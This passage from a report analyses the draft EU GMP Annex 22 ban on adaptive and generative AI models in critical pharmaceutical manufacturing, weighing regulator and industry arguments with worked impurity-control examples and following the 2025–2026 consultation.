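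A controller can still respond to new measurements under the ban on dynamic models. For example, a static predictive controller can raise the temperature when the spectrometer shows a slow reaction, because the new reading is an input and the model's parameters stay the same. A controller that uses data from a finished batch to revise its parameters for the next one is dynamic.

The draft doesn't address whether a controller is learning during use if it estimates the reaction rate afresh in each batch, using a fixed formula and only that batch's measurements. The better argument is that it isn't, because the formula never changes and the same measurements always produce the same estimate, so the company can test the whole calculation in advance. An inspector could still call the rate a parameter that the model has learned.

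Its treatment of varying outputs raises a similar problem. An optimiser that starts from a random point is probabilistic, but the variation is almost harmless if it might propose 66.0°C on one run and 66.1°C on the next. A language model set up to give identical answers to identical prompts could still propose 64°C or 68°C depending on how an operator words the request. Repeatability is useful for investigations, but a company also needs to know how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

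### Why a validated model should stay the same

The argument for exclusion is that a company validates a model so that it can rely on the test results when it later uses the model. Drapeau describes the validated state as a claim about continuity, meaning that the old evidence remains meaningful only if the system in use is sufficiently connected to the one the company tested. Continuous learning weakens that connection each time the model changes.

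Suppose, for example, that a simple adaptive controller re-estimates the coefficient in the impurity formula from the last five batches, all made at 64°C for six hours. The true coefficient is 0.008, but with so few batches the estimate is typically off by about 0.0017. About one time in six, the estimate will be 0.0063 or lower. The controller would then calculate that it could raise (T − 60)(t − 4) to about 24 and still keep predicted impurity at 0.25%. At those settings, more than a third of batches would fail. The original validation would not have revealed the problem, because the original model had the right coefficient.

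Generative models add further difficulties. Drapeau notes that a manufacturer without access to a language model's training data cannot show that its test cases were absent from that data. The probability that a language model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so it is a poor basis for an "undecided" result. A supplier that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer noticing. The manufacturer could avoid this by running a fixed version on its own computers, but the other two problems would remain.

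There is also a practical case for a firm rule. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a model's parameters are frozen. Judging whether a company has adequately controlled a model that keeps changing takes much more expertise, and inspectors in different countries might reach different conclusions.

### Why industry objects to a ban

ISPE asked EMA to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It argued that the annex should set out what regulators expect of these models instead of excluding them. For generative outputs, it suggested measures such as calibration, which shows whether events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time.

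ISPE also objected to dividing applications into critical and non-critical. ICH's guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree, and its advice on process models has three levels of impact. ISPE added that the draft doesn't define "direct impact", so cautious companies might apply the annex more widely than necessary. A model that sets a reaction temperature clearly has a direct impact, but one that decides which of two acceptable deliveries of starting material to use first is harder to classify.

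IFPMA called the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. It considered the wording especially important because EU annexes are regulation and PIC/S may spread them internationally. It acknowledged that most current manufacturing applications use locked algorithms, which suggests that an exclusion would disrupt little current practice and that IFPMA objects mainly to the limits on future uses.

EFPIA's *Application of AI in a GMP / Manufacturing environment* (2024), which predates the draft annex, argued that existing GMP rules on risk assessment, validation and change control were robust enough for AI. It said companies' risk assessments should consider the extent of human intervention and whether a model is trained once before use or continues to train itself. It also proposed periodic retesting and extra consideration for fully automated systems that learn within a measurable range. Companies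 would design thresholds, notifications and points for human intervention, and verify that these work.

The impurity example also gives some support to the industry's argument, because the process can change while a frozen model stays the same. Suppose a controller operates on the 18.8 boundary and the true coefficient rises to 0.010. With a static model, about 35% of batches would fail until somebody noticed and retrained the model. An adaptive model that used five batches from those conditions would estimate the new coefficient to within about 0.0007. It could then reduce (T − 60)(t − 4) to about 15, bringing the failure rate back to roughly 5%.

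Drapeau compares AI models to the people pharmaceutical companies already rely on, who may respond differently to the same information on different days. GMP manages this variability through training, procedures, monitoring and clear responsibility, without requiring people to be deterministic. The comparison is useful for a model that advises one person, but weaker for one that runs 20 tanks. One bad update can affect all 20 tanks at once, whereas 20 operators are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning.

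The industry is right that a model's type is a poor guide to its risk. But the case for allowing adaptive models is much stronger than the case for letting generative models choose settings. An adaptive model offers faster correction when the process changes, and a company can test its learning rule against simulated changes. A language model has no obvious advantage over an ordinary optimiser for choosing a temperature. It is more likely to be useful for finding a relevant maintenance note or deviation report for an operator to read.

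### A fixed check around an unpredictable model

A company might address the regulators' concern with a separate design space check, like the one recommended earlier for static controllers. The model's answers could still change or vary, but the check would block any setting outside the approved region.

This limits some of the risk. If the registered boundary is 18.8 and the coefficient is correct, the chance of failing the impurity test is at most 5% at any permitted setting the model picks. The check would also have stopped the adaptive controller from moving to 24. But the chance of failure at the usual target is less than 0.01%, so quality could still fall a lot within the permitted range.

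The company can lower the worst-case failure rate by using a narrower region. If it limits (T − 60)(t − 4) to 13.4, the worst permitted setting fails about 0.1% of the time, or 1.4% if the true coefficient is 0.010. This limit still permits about 70% of the region studied. For a simple process with one well-understood impurity, a fixed check like this would address most of the concern about bad settings.

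The check on permitted settings would not catch a failure to act. In the glucose example, the cells doubled their consumption at 6 p.m. If an unpredictable model left the pump at its old rate, the check would not intervene because that rate is permitted, and glucose would fall below its limit the next morning. The company would need a second safeguard that monitors the glucose level and switches control to a simpler method when the level approaches a limit.

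A check on each setting can also miss a harmful sequence of settings. In the heated tank, an hour at 69°C was acceptable at the start of the batch but not at the end. An unpredictable model could produce sequences that nobody had tested, so the check would have to calculate the effect of the whole temperature history. For a biological product, where the cells respond to earlier conditions and routine tests miss some attributes, the company may not know enough to write such a check.

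The company could let an adaptive model tighten its own limits immediately but require a retest before it loosens them. If the coefficient appeared to rise to 0.010, the controller could move back to 15 without waiting for approval. If it appeared to fall to 0.0063, the controller would have to stay where it was until the company confirmed the result. This works only where one direction of change is clearly safer. A cooler reaction makes less impurity but may leave more starting material unreacted, and with glucose, both too much and too little are harmful.

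None of this would satisfy the current draft. The model determines which permitted setting the process uses, and that choice can raise the failure rate from almost zero to 5%. An inspector could reasonably conclude that the model has a direct impact on quality, even if the company argues that the fixed check performs the critical function and the model only makes suggestions to it.

### The consultation and the final text

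The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025, together with revisions of the GMP chapter on documentation and the annex on computerised systems. The draft received about 1,300 comments. According to EMA (2026), industry associations asked for more flexibility at a meeting in February 2026, including possibly allowing generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they did not yet have a position on the request and expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year.

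By April, the drafting group had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that one of the main themes was opposition to banning particular technologies outright. In May, Cuddy told O'Connell that the group was considering moving away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and looking instead at a model's impact on quality and patient safety and at how a company could reduce the risk.

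EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the six topics of the open first day to speakers from the industry bodies EFPIA, ISPE and PDA (an association for pharmaceutical manufacturing professionals). The longest presentation, at 75 minutes, was on validating models and managing them over their life. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

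EMA's questions to the experts went beyond generative AI. It asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how companies should validate them. It also asked how guardrails could remain effective after a model is retrained, what evidence would show that they work, and whether some models might take so much effort to control that companies should not use them. These questions suggest that EMA was seriously considering a change, but they don't commit it to one. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published it.

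The timetable has slipped. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, gave early 2027 as the publication date. In August, Drapeau reported that the inspectors' work plan called for delivering a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. These dates are compatible because the Commission would still have to publish the text after receiving it. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft.

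The minutes record a plan to align the annex with forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice. The proposed European Biotech Act would also require EMA to develop AI guidance covering manufacturing, among other areas. For now, the exclusion of adaptive and generative models from critical applications is a published, non-binding proposal. However, a company planning to install a controller in 2027 would take a considerable risk by assuming that the final annex will drop the exclusion.
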